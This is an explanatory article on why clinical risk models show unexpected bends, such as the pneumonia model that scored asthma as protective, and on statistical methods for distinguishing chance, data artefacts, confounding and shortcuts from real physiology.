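# Unexpected bends in medical risk models: telling data artefacts, confounding and shortcuts from real physiology

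## Risk curves and the asthma finding

A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns the probability of an outcome, often death. A risk curve shows how that predicted risk changes with one input while the others stay fixed. Most risk curves match what a doctor would expect, with older and sicker patients at higher risk. Some have an unexpected bend, a stretch where a worse measurement or an extra disease goes with a lower predicted risk. The bend may reflect how the body works, but it may equally reflect how hospitals recorded their data, whom they treated or whom they admitted. Good accuracy on test data does not distinguish between these explanations. The best-known example concerns patients with pneumonia.

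### The Pittsburgh pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia that starts outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cost was a large part of the motive, because inpatient care cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care, according to figures in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues' *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005). The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

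The main dataset covered 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, and about 11% of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. Clinical experts had picked 46 inputs they knew or suspected to matter, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

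One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for if-then statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples of its rules, such as one that classes a patient with systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die. One set of rules met that target, labelling 1,521 test patients (35%) low risk, of whom 15 died. Taken at face value, this result suggested that about a third of the admissions were avoidable.

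The rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not include this rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it, and Caruana had worked on the project as a graduate student. The 2015 paper's explanation is that hospitals usually admitted patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana's 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, add that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

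The pattern was true of the patients in the data, but it was dangerous in a model meant to guide hospital admissions. Hospitals using a tool that scored asthma as protective would send home the kind of patients whose survival had depended on being admitted.

Ambrosino and colleagues, who worked on the project, warned that a model trained only on inpatients learns the risk of dying in hospital, which need not match the risk of dying at home. The 1997 paper states the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That assumption fails for asthma. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would supply the missing data, but Cooper and colleagues judged it unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. The project's later dataset of 2,287 patients helps because it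 includes outpatients, but doctors still chose who went home, presumably picking the patients who looked well enough.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team still decided against using them on patients. A neural network is a black-box model, which means nobody can read its workings directly and people must probe it through its predictions. If the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly had too. The team knew several ways to patch that fault, but they worried about the faults they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example.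 If pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective, and there would be no readable rule to reveal it. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change.

### Log-odds and additive models

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a kind of model that keeps the readability of logistic regression and gives up less accuracy. A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

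g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death p. The x's are the inputs, each f is a curve for one input, called a shape function, and b0 is a constant that sets the baseline. Every f must be a straight line in logistic regression, but in a GAM each can take whatever shape fits the data.

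The function g puts the probability on a scale where contributions can be added up. For a yes-or-no outcome that scale is usually log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 - p))

A patient with a 10% risk of death has odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and log-odds of -2.20. If one input adds 1 to the log-odds, the total becomes -1.20, and converting back with p = 1 / (1 + e^1.20) gives a risk of 23%. If the input subtracts 1 instead, the risk falls to about 4%. Equal steps in log-odds can therefore change the probability by different amounts, but each step of +1 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

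The age curve from 2015 is one such graph. It is flat at about -0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For someone whose other inputs add up to a 10% risk, the predicted risk is roughly 8% at age 50 and 14% at age 86.

The accuracy of the five models in that study was close:

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
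| LogitBoost (decision trees fitted in sequence) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with 10 added pairs of interacting inputs | 0.858 |

The gaps are small, and the ranking matters less than the readable model losing no accuracy here. Like the rule learner, the additive model with pairs had learned that asthma lowers risk, but it showed the pattern as a separate graph that an analyst could inspect and, if necessary, edit.

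A curve is monotone if it only rises or only falls. A non-monotone curve changes direction at least once, and may form a valley, with the lowest risk at a middle value, or a peak, with the highest risk there. Valleys often reflect real physiology. In the pneumonia model, for example, risk is low at body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C and higher on both sides. Peaks are more suspicious. The standard example is the creatinine curve, in which patients with very poor kidney function appear safer than patients with moderately poor function. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its "curve" has only two points and cannot change direction. It still counts as an unexpected bend because risk falls from no to yes, when it should rise according to medical knowledge.

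### How large the effect is, and whether it is real

Besides asthma, the 2015 model scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Nobody had noticed these last two in the 1990s. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimated the size of all three associations after adjusting for the other recorded inputs. The last column of this table applies their figures to a patient whose risk would be 10% without the condition.

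| Condition | Change in odds of death | Change in log-odds | Risk, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of chest pain | down more than 30% | below -0.36 | under 7.2% |
| Asthma | down 20% | -0.22 | 8.2% |
| Chronic lung disease | down 18% | -0.20 | 8.4% |

These effects are modest for an individual patient, but they could easily move people across an admission cutoff. Lengerich and colleagues report that the estimates barely depend on the type of model. But they used the same 1980s hospital records as the earlier studies, so the agreement between the 1995, 2015 and 2025 results is not independent confirmation.

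Other data do show the asthma pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Zein and colleagues (2017), in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, studied US patients in hospital with pneumonia, urinary tract infections or skin infections. The adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.41, according to Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017), so patients with asthma had less than half the odds of dying that other patients had. Among people in Spanish hospitals with COVID-19, the ratio was 0.73, according to the meta-analysis *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*.

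It is less certain that treatment fully explains the asthma finding. None of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data records intensive care or any other treatment, so those models could not test the intensive care explanation. Zein and colleagues started from the physiological idea that asthma keeps inflammatory pathways active, which might protect against sepsis. In the cohort study *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, all patients had severe sepsis and were already in intensive care, yet 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Easier access to intensive care cannot by itself produce that gap, but it could do so indirectly if doctors send patients with asthma to intensive care when they are less ill.

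Caruana and colleagues call the chest pain input "history of chest pain" and suspect that such patients get earlier and more aggressive care, as with asthma. But the 1997 paper lists it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. The input would then describe the current illness rather than the patient's past, and the explanation might have to change. A systematic review covering 33,148 people, which AAFP's *Clinical Evidence Handbook* summarises, also found the association, with an odds ratio of 0.5 for pleuritic pain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8).

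### One curve, three questions

Someone can decide how to use the model without settling all of this first. The decision depends mostly on which question they want to use the curve to answer, and there are at least three possibilities.

An insurer forecasting claims needs to know who will die under current care. For this purpose the asthma curve is correct, because patients with asthma will go on getting prompt and intensive care, and fewer of them will die. According to Caruana's slides, the pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. The forecast holds only while care stays the same, and care will change once a hospital uses the model to decide who gets a bed.

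*Who would die without the treatment?* This is close to what an admitting doctor needs to know. It concerns underlying risk, the risk a patient would face without the treatment in question. The data contain observed risk, which mixes treated and untreated patients:

observed risk = t × (risk if treated) + (1 - t) × (risk if untreated)

where t is the share of patients who get the treatment. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die at home and 8% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, t is 1, the second term vanishes and the model learns 8% against 10%. The figure of 20% appears nowhere in the data, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would reveal it. Caruana gave a similar example to the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024: if a hospital gives aspirin to every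 patient with a certain heart condition, its records cannot show what happens to patients who go without. Caruana described such patterns as "statistically true in the data" and wrong for the intended use.

If the asthma curve is read as showing what would happen if the measurement were changed, it implies that curing someone's asthma would raise their odds of dying from pneumonia by a quarter. Nobody is likely to act on that, but the mistake is easier to make with a laboratory value that a drug can change. Lengerich and colleagues warn that an automated system might treat a falsely safe range as a target. Even knowing the underlying risk would not be enough to predict the effect of changing an input. For example, admission from a nursing home is one of the 46 inputs and may well mark frail patients, but changing a patient's address on the day they fall ill would not make them less frail.

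### Causes other than physiology

Much of the trouble with asthma is a form of confounding, a misleading association between an input and an outcome that arises because something else affects both. Age is the textbook case: if patients with asthma were younger than the rest, they would die less often for that reason alone. A GAM that includes age can adjust for this. It cannot adjust for how quickly a patient sought help or how worried the doctor was, because nobody recorded those things. (Strictly, intensive care is a consequence of having asthma and not a common cause, but much of the literature on these models uses "confounding" for treatment effects too.)

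Besides real physiology, an unexpected bend has five possible causes:

- Chance: a few unusual patients can bend a curve where data are sparse, which is probably why the 2015 age curve dips after 100.
- Data artefact: the way people measured, coded or filled in the values can create a pattern that has nothing to do with the patients' condition, as with the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia data, where normal and missing values were both stored as zero.
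- Treatment: sicker patients may get care that lowers their observed risk below that of patients who were less ill to begin with.
- Selection: entry into the data may depend on things related to both the input and the outcome, as when a database of inpatients leaves out everyone whom a doctor sent home.
- Shortcut: the model may rely on a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

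Several of these can affect the same curve. With asthma, intensive treatment, earlier arrival at hospital and a lower threshold for admission would all lower the curve, and the 1980s records are not enough to separate their effects.

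## Drawing the curve and ruling out noise

Before looking for a medical explanation of a bend, an analyst should rule out chance and the method that drew the curve as causes. How to do both checks depends on whether the curve came from an additive model or a black box.

### How an explainable boosting machine fits its curves

The 2015 pneumonia model belongs to a family now known as explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are GAMs whose curves are sums of many small decision trees. The open-source package InterpretML fits them. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* sets out the method, and InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives the default settings. For a yes-or-no outcome the steps are roughly these:

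1. The program sorts the values of each input into bins, up to 1,024 per input, and gives every bin a score of zero. At this point the model predicts the same risk for everyone.
2. It takes one input, say age, and compares each patient's outcome with the current prediction. It then fits a tree with two leaves, which amounts to a single cut, such as under 70 against 70 and over.
3. It moves the scores on each side of the cut a small way towards the outcomes. The learning rate is 0.015, so each step covers 1.5% of the distance.
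4. It goes on to the next input and works on whatever error remains. After the last input it starts again with the first.
5. It stops when more rounds no longer improve the predictions for the 15% of patients it held back.
6. It repeats the whole process 14 times, holding back different patients each time, and averages the 14 results.

Suppose that 11% of all patients died, with rates of 14% among those aged 70 or over and 6% among the rest. The first cut at 70 would raise the older group's log-odds by only about 0.005, so building the age curve takes many such steps. Because each of these trees uses only one input, the program can add all the age trees into a lookup table with one score per bin, which looks like a staircase when plotted.

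Since version 0.5.1 (February 2024), the program has by default mixed strict rotation with "greedy" steps, which update whichever input is expected to improve the model most. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that this can change the curves, so two analysts with the same patients but different versions may see different bends. Setting greedy_ratio to 0 restores strict rotation.

The program adds pairs of interacting inputs after the single curves. By default, it now adds three pairs per input, which would mean 138 pairs for the 46 pneumonia inputs, compared with 10 in the 2015 model. Any pair that includes age carries part of the effect of age, so the age curve alone doesn't show the whole effect. In the 2015 model, for example, risk rose with age among patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer.

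Several of these settings can create or hide a bend. If the 9,847 training patients from 2015 were spread over 1,024 bins, each bin would hold fewer than 10 patients on average, and a leaf may contain as few as four. A few chance survivals can therefore pull down the far end of a curve. Wide bins can hide a bend. If one bin covers every creatinine value above 5 mg/dL, the curve cannot show any rise or fall within that range.

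Smoothing also affects the shape of the curve. According to InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs*, the program makes its early cuts at random places, which produces a smooth initial curve, and only later looks for the cuts that help most. Older GAMs use splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces. Caruana and colleagues fitted a spline model to the pneumonia data and found that it missed detail in the age curve and that its accuracy was lower, closer to that of logistic regression. Lengerich and colleagues chose trees because splines can miss sudden jumps, but tree-based curves also show more of the noise.

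A curve can run through a range that contains no patients. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, point to the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model, which is flat at +0.22 between 38 and 125 beats per minute. The data have no recorded heart rates in that range, and the program drew the curve across the gap. A histogram of the patients under each curve makes such gaps obvious.

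### Curves for black-box models

Because a black-box model has no lookup table to plot, all the methods below feed it altered patient data and record how its predictions change. They differ mainly in which patients they average over.

The simplest way to draw the curve is to take one patient and vary a single input, for example creatinine from 0.5 to 10 mg/dL, while keeping everything else fixed. This gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which involves no averaging and so shows exactly what the model would predict for that patient. But almost no patients have a creatinine of 10 and otherwise perfect kidney tests, so the model had little or no data to learn from there, and a bend in that part of the curve may only reflect how it extrapolates.

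Partial dependence repeats the exercise for every patient and averages the results:

PD(v) = (1/n) × sum over all patients i of f(v, other inputs of patient i)

Here f is the model's prediction, v is the value under test and n is the number of patients. The average includes the impossible combinations. It can also hide a bend. If risk rises with the input in half the patients and falls in the other half, the average may be flat. Plotting each patient's curve makes these opposing trends visible.

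*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how much impossible combinations of inputs can distort a partial dependence curve. The test data had 200 cases and two nearly equal inputs, and the outcome was exactly x1 + x2². Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. At x1 = 0.2 the curve was much too high, because it averaged in predictions for cases with a low x1 and a high x2, which did not occur in the data. Neural networks fitted to 50 fresh datasets often gave useless partial dependence curves, even though the networks predicted very well.

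Apley's alternative is accumulated local effects (ALE). It divides the input's range into bins, usually with equal numbers of patients. For each patient in a bin, the analyst gets two predictions, one with the input at the bin's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge, and subtracts:

change in bin k = average over patients in bin k of [f(upper edge, other inputs) - f(lower edge, other inputs)]

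Adding up these changes from left to right gives the curve. Each patient's value moves only within one bin, so a creatinine of 1 is never changed to 10. In the neural network test, the ALE curves stayed close to the truth all 50 times. A partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 25 times as many predictions as an ALE curve.

ALE also has weaknesses. With few patients per bin, the estimated changes are noisy, and because the curve is a running total, an error in one bin shifts everything to its right. Wide bins can average out a rise and a fall within the same bin. Interactions can also make the ALE and partial dependence plots disagree. Suppose the model's prediction is x1 × x2, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. The partial dependence curve for x1 is flat, while the ALE curve is proportional to r × (x1² - 1), which gives a valley if r is positive and a peak if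 r is negative. Apley does not think either curve is clearly right, and advises against reading single-input curves by themselves when interactions are strong. An analyst who finds a bend in only one of the plots should look at pairs of inputs before considering treatment or physiology as an explanation.

SHAP, another widely used method, divides each patient's prediction among the inputs. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and credits each input with the change it causes in the prediction. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per patient, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its credit on the vertical axis. A wide vertical spread at one value is a sign of interactions.

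SHAP has to assume values for the inputs that are still hidden. The marginal version fills them in from patients in general, which again produces impossible combinations. The conditional version fills them in from patients who resemble this one. Zhu and Apley (2025) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that the conditional version avoids or reduces the extrapolation but can make correlated inputs look much less important than they are.

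### Two inputs that carry the same information

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the true log-odds is x1. Then every model of the form

log-odds = a × x1 + (1 - a) × x2

makes the same predictions, whatever the value of a. With a = 2 the model is 2*x1 - x2. For a patient whose two values are both 3, it gives 6 - 3 = 3, which is correct. Yet its curve for x2 falls by 1 for every unit, and x2 looks protective. Test data cannot expose the fault if the two inputs are equal there too. It starts to matter when they come apart, for instance because a laboratory changes how it measures one of them.

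The methods disagree about this model, as the slopes of their x2 curves show:

| Method | Whom it averages over | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual curve | nobody else | -1 |
| Partial dependence | all patients | -1 |
| ALE | patients with x2 in the same bin | -1 |
| Marginal SHAP | all patients, for the hidden inputs | -1 |
| Conditional SHAP | patients who match on the revealed inputs | +1/2 |
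| Plain average of predictions at each value of x2 | patients with that value | +1 |

ALE doesn't help here, because the falling slope really is in the model. The plain average (Apley calls it a marginal plot, or M plot) is useful here because it mixes in the effects of everything correlated with the input, though this usually makes it a poor guide to what the input itself does. If the plain average rises while the partial dependence curve falls, another input correlated with this one is raising the prediction as this one lowers it.

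Hospital data rarely contain exact copies of an input but often contain near copies. For example, the pneumonia data include both blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which rise when the kidneys fail. In an ordinary regression, if two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The sum of the two coefficients is still well determined, so chance can easily make one negative and the other too large.

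Inputs can also overlap because of how they are defined. The pneumonia data have one input for asthma and another for the number of diseases. If that number includes asthma, having asthma changes both inputs, and the asthma graph shows only part of its effect on the model's prediction.

Rotation gives EBMs some protection. Suppose x1 and x2 are exact copies that strictly take turns, starting with x1, and each step removes a fraction r of the remaining error. Then x1 gets 1/(2 - r) of the effect and x2 gets (1 - r)/(2 - r). At a learning rate of 0.015 the shares are 50.4% and 49.6%, so both curves rise by about half the true amount. At a learning rate of 1, x1 would get the whole effect. The argument is weaker for near copies, where later steps can fit the small differences between them, and for the newer greedy steps, which need not take turns.

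The most direct check is to refit the model without x1. If the x2 curve turns from falling to rising and accuracy barely changes, the two inputs contain overlapping information and the bend is little evidence of how x2 itself affects risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing correlated inputs will change the curves of the inputs that remain. An analyst can find candidates for this check by trying to predict each input from all the others, since a table of pairwise correlations misses an input that duplicates a combination of several.

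Another clue is that, across fits to resampled data, the curves for x1 and x2 will move in opposite directions while their sum hardly moves. If that sum rises steadily when plotted over the combinations of values that patients have, the model's predictions for real patients are sensible despite the odd-looking curve.

### How few patients can bend a curve

The 2015 age curve levels off at around age 90 and drops above age 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably not real and might be due to mild overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data. Very few of the patients were 95 or older, and the error bars from 90 to 106 were wide enough for a flat line to fit inside them. In a footnote, they mention another possibility, that people who reach 100 may belong to a rare group with genetic traits that help them survive. We can't tell from the data which explanation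 is right.

Some arithmetic shows how easily such a drop can arise. Suppose the true risk of death is 25% at every age above 90, and the last stretch of the curve contains 20 patients. On average five of them die. The probability of exactly k deaths is

C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20 - k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 20. Adding this up for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 22.5%. So in more than one dataset in five, the observed death rate in this group would be 15% or less, and the curve would seem to show a large fall in risk where there is none. With 200 patients and the same true risk, a rate of 15% or less means 30 deaths or fewer instead of the expected 50. The probability of that is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400.

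A model with dozens of inputs has dozens of risk curves, and data are sparse at the ends of each, so some will bend there by chance. The key check is how many patients, and especially how many deaths, lie beyond the bend. Even a large dataset doesn't rule out chance if only 20 of its patients are in that range.

### Bootstrap bands

Analysts usually show this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. They then refit the model and repeat the process, perhaps a hundred times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the curves at each value is a 95% band. Lengerich and colleagues raised the number of resamples from 10 to 100 to get better bands, and caution that sparse data can produce apparent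 jumps.

Caruana and colleagues also used 100 rounds, but drew error bars at plus or minus one standard deviation of the refitted curves. They rejected the standard error of the mean, which would have been ten times narrower, because resampling is known to underestimate the variance of complex models. Even so, these bars give about 68% coverage at best, so a reader used to 95% intervals should roughly double them.

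The underestimate can be severe. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, fitted EBMs with 250 bootstrap resamples to simulated datasets of 1,000 cases with known true values. The 95% intervals for the model's predictions contained the truth only 29% of the time with 5 inputs and 51% with 20. The team's own method came very close to 95%, with intervals about five to seven times as wide. It changes how the model adds up its trees and so far covers only numerical outcomes, so it cannot yet supply bands for a model of death or survival.

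A band can be too narrow for several reasons, one of which is specific to how the software resamples. By default, each of InterpretML's 14 repeats trains on 85% of the patients, so any two repeats share most of their data. For a simple average, the spread between such samples is only 42% of the true standard error, and a nominal 95% band would cover the truth about 59% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by drawing proper bootstrap samples and refitting the whole model on each.

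A proper bootstrap still misses any error that is the same in every refit. If the program smooths away a sharp peak, it will do so every time, and the band will be narrow but in the wrong place. Resampling patients one by one creates another problem because it treats them as independent. The pneumonia patients came from only 78 hospitals, and patients in the same hospital share doctors and habits of care. Resampling whole hospitals accounts for that similarity.

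A band shows the uncertainty at each value separately, but a bend is a difference between two values. It is better to compute the log-odds at the suspected peak minus the log-odds further along in each refit, and look at the spread of that difference. If the difference is below zero in 20 of 100 refits, the fall is not well established. The analyst should choose the two values before looking at the data, or choose them on one half of the patients and test the difference on the other half, because the highest and lowest points of a noisy curve will always differ.

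### Other seeds and other models

Fitting a model involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. InterpretML uses 42 by default, so rerunning the same code gives the same curve and is no evidence that a bend is real. If a bend disappears with other seeds, it came from the random choices made in fitting. A bend that stays may still be due to chance in which patients were sampled, because every refit uses the same patients.

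Comparing the curve with those from other types of model is a stronger check. An analyst can refit the pneumonia data with splines, for example, or draw ALE curves for a random forest. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared many ways of fitting GAMs and found that equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory curves. They judged the tree-based ones the most trustworthy overall, partly because models that use only a few inputs can miss patterns in rare groups of patients. If only the EBM has the bend, the other models may have smoothed it away, or the EBM may have fitted noise. Counting the patients in that range usually helps to tell which.

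If different models show the same bend, the bend is in the data, but it could still be due to chance. The real test is whether it appears again in new patients. Caruana and colleagues suggested training on another sample to see whether the smaller jump in risk at age 86 persisted.

### Testing for a change of direction

Many researchers test for a peak or a valley by adding the square of the input to a regression:

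log-odds = c + a × x + b × x²

If b is significantly different from zero, the relationship is not a straight line, but they also conclude that the curve turns. A risk that climbs steeply and then levels off can also make b significant, even though its curve never turns.

A quadratic fit can show a peak where the true curve has none. For example, ln(x) always rises, but if the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the parabola that fits it best is -5x² + 8x - 3.33, which peaks at x = 0.8 and falls over the last fifth of the range. More data will not remove this false peak and will only make it more statistically significant. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) reports that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can find a U-shape in such data 100% of the time. According to Simonsohn, the more careful version of the test in Lind and Mehlum's *With or Without U?* does not solve the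 problem, because it is valid only if the true curve is itself a parabola.

A quadratic model can produce a false peak because it fits one formula to the whole range. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a survey of 188 workers in which creativity seemed to peak at a moderate level of AI use. The quadratic term was significant. But 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. The parabola had to bend sharply to fit the crowded low end, which forced it downwards at higher scores. When Simonsohn left out the workers at the low end, the peak disappeared, although all the data around the supposed decline were still included. Medical measurements often have the same lopsided distribution, with most patients near normal and a few far above it.

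Simonsohn's two-lines test avoids the formula. It splits the data at a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. There is a U-shape, or an upside-down one, only if the two slopes have opposite signs and are individually significant. In the creativity data the test gave p = 0.81. Each slope estimates the average trend on its side, so the lines need not describe the true curve and must be free not to meet at the breakpoint. Forcing them to meet can produce many false positives.

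The position of the breakpoint affects the test's power, or chance of detecting a real turn. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. The R function *twolines* first fits a smooth curve, finds its highest or lowest interior point and adjusts the breakpoint from there. It can also include other inputs, which medical analyses nearly always need. The test requires robust standard errors, which allow for noise that varies across the range. A reader of Simonsohn's post found a case where the false-positive rate was about 20% without them.

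Many risk curves turn more than once. In the pneumonia data, risk falls to a valley at a creatinine level near 1 mg/dL, rises to a peak near 3.5 mg/dL, and then falls again. A test with a single breakpoint over the whole range might find the harmless valley and miss the peak. An analyst interested in the peak should test only the values above 1 mg/dL, and choose that limit in advance. If an automated change-point search suggested where the curve turns, the test should use patients who were not included in the search.

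A non-significant result is weak evidence when the second line is fitted to few patients. The pneumonia data are very unlikely to produce a significant slope in either direction for ages above 100, so the test cannot show that risk keeps rising there.

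## Searching a whole model for unexpected bends

Bootstrap bands and tests for a change of direction help once someone has noticed a suspicious bend, but someone has to find it first. With InterpretML's default settings, the pneumonia model would have 184 graphs, including those for pairs of variables, and nobody looks at all of them with equal care. An analyst can run statistical tests on every curve, try the model on made-up patients, show the curves to doctors or ask a language model to review them. These methods catch different faults, and all of them raise false alarms.

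### Tests for jumps and turns

Lengerich and colleagues use one test for sudden jumps in a risk curve and another for changes of direction. A jump can show where doctors start or change a treatment, though it is not itself a bend. In the pneumonia data, for example, risk rises abruptly as systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg.

The jump test takes one cut point and makes a second version of the curve, in which a straight line joins the levels on either side of the cut and everything else stays the same. It then compares how well the two versions predict what happened to the patients:

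T = log-likelihood with the jump - log-likelihood with the straight line

A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each patient's actual outcome. T is positive if the jump fits better. For a patient whose predicted risk is 20% with the jump and 17% with the line, T rises by ln(0.20/0.17), or 0.163, if the patient dies and falls by ln(0.83/0.80), or 0.037, if the patient survives. When the true risk is 20%, T rises on average by only about 0.3 per 100 such patients, so it would take about 1,000 of them near the cut for T to reach 3. A T of 3 means that the outcomes are about 20 times as probable with the jump as with the line.

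The published derivation makes the comparison using only the values of one curve. In a log-odds model, however, the probability of an outcome depends on the patient's total, so calculating both log-likelihoods from the whole model is safer. Using held-out patients is also better, because the program chose the jump to fit the training patients.

The test for a change of direction uses only the sign of each slope. It goes along the curve, records whether each step leads up or down, and ignores flat stretches. (The printed slope formula has a stray "- 1" that is probably a misplaced subscript. Anyone who codes it literally will find that almost every slope is negative.) The record might look like this:

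+ + + + - + + - - - + - - -

A change-point method then finds where the mix of signs shifts, which here is after the seventh step. The single minus near the start does not count as a turn because one odd sign among many is probably noise. Repeating the search on bootstrap refits shows how stable the turning point is.

Because the test ignores the size of the steps, ten falls of 0.001 count for more than one fall of 0.5. At the sparse upper end of a laboratory value, the curve may consist of three or four wide steps, so a large drop may add only one minus sign and go unnoticed. The test also can't find the asthma pattern, because a yes-or-no input has only one slope, and it can't find a curve that falls steadily where it should rise. To catch these, the analyst needs a list of expected directions, ideally drawn up with a doctor before anyone has seen the curves.

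False alarms add up because both tests run at every cut point. A model with 20 numerical inputs and 100 cut points per input has 2,000 places to test. Even if there were no real jumps, a 5% error rate would produce about 100 false alarms. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the package ebm_utils as containing tools for both searches.

### Is it safe to search only for peaks?

Lengerich and colleagues search only for peaks. They expect valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. A peak can appear when a treatment that starts at some threshold lowers the risk of the sickest patients. On the pneumonia creatinine curve, the rule skips the valley and finds the peak, as intended.

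But some peaks are real physiology. In *Antibody-dependent enhancement of severe dengue disease in humans* (2017), Katzelnick, Gresh and colleagues followed children in Nicaragua and found that the risk of severe dengue was highest within a narrow middle range of existing dengue antibodies. The review *Dengue Vaccines in a Changing Epidemiological Landscape* describes a mechanism in which antibodies too few to neutralise the virus can still bind to it, forming complexes that enter certain immune cells more easily. An analyst who forced the curve to only rise or only fall would remove a real effect.

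The carotid artery in the neck may provide another example, although the evidence is disputed. A severe narrowing there can cause a stroke. In near-occlusion, the narrowing is so tight that the artery beyond it shrinks, and according to *Quantifying Carotid Stenosis* the stroke risk is then lower than with a severe narrowing without near-occlusion. *Symptomatic carotid near-occlusion causes a high risk of recurrent ipsilateral ischemic stroke* reaches the opposite conclusion. The landmark trials included only 262 patients with near-occlusion, according to *Risk of early stroke recurrence and procedural stroke or death*, and sources disagree about who they were. One reports that 94% did not have full collapse of the artery, while another says the older imaging mainly detected patients who did. The degree of narrowing is also hard to express as a percentage in near-occlusion, so some of these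 patients may be in the wrong place on the horizontal axis. Someone whose model showed risk peaking at severe narrowing and then falling could not tell from the literature whether the peak was real.

Dips can be misleading too. No healthy state explains a dip in the risk of death between ages 50 and 60, yet a search for peaks would miss it. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted such a dip in one of their simulated test models.

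Treatment can also produce a valley. Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 10% at a low level of some measurement, 15% at a middle level and 20% at a high level, and treatment halves it. Doctors treat nobody at the low level, 90% of patients at the middle level and only 10% at the high level, perhaps because they consider the sickest patients too frail. The observed risks are then 10%, 8.25% and 19%, so the middle level looks the healthiest.

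So the rule saves work but is not safe as the only filter. It is safer to skip a valley only if its lowest point lies within the range doctors regard as normal.

### Made-up patients

Statistical tests need a curve for each input, and a neural network that reads two days of hourly measurements does not produce one. The alternative is to invent patients whose condition is clearly bad and check whether the predicted risk goes up.

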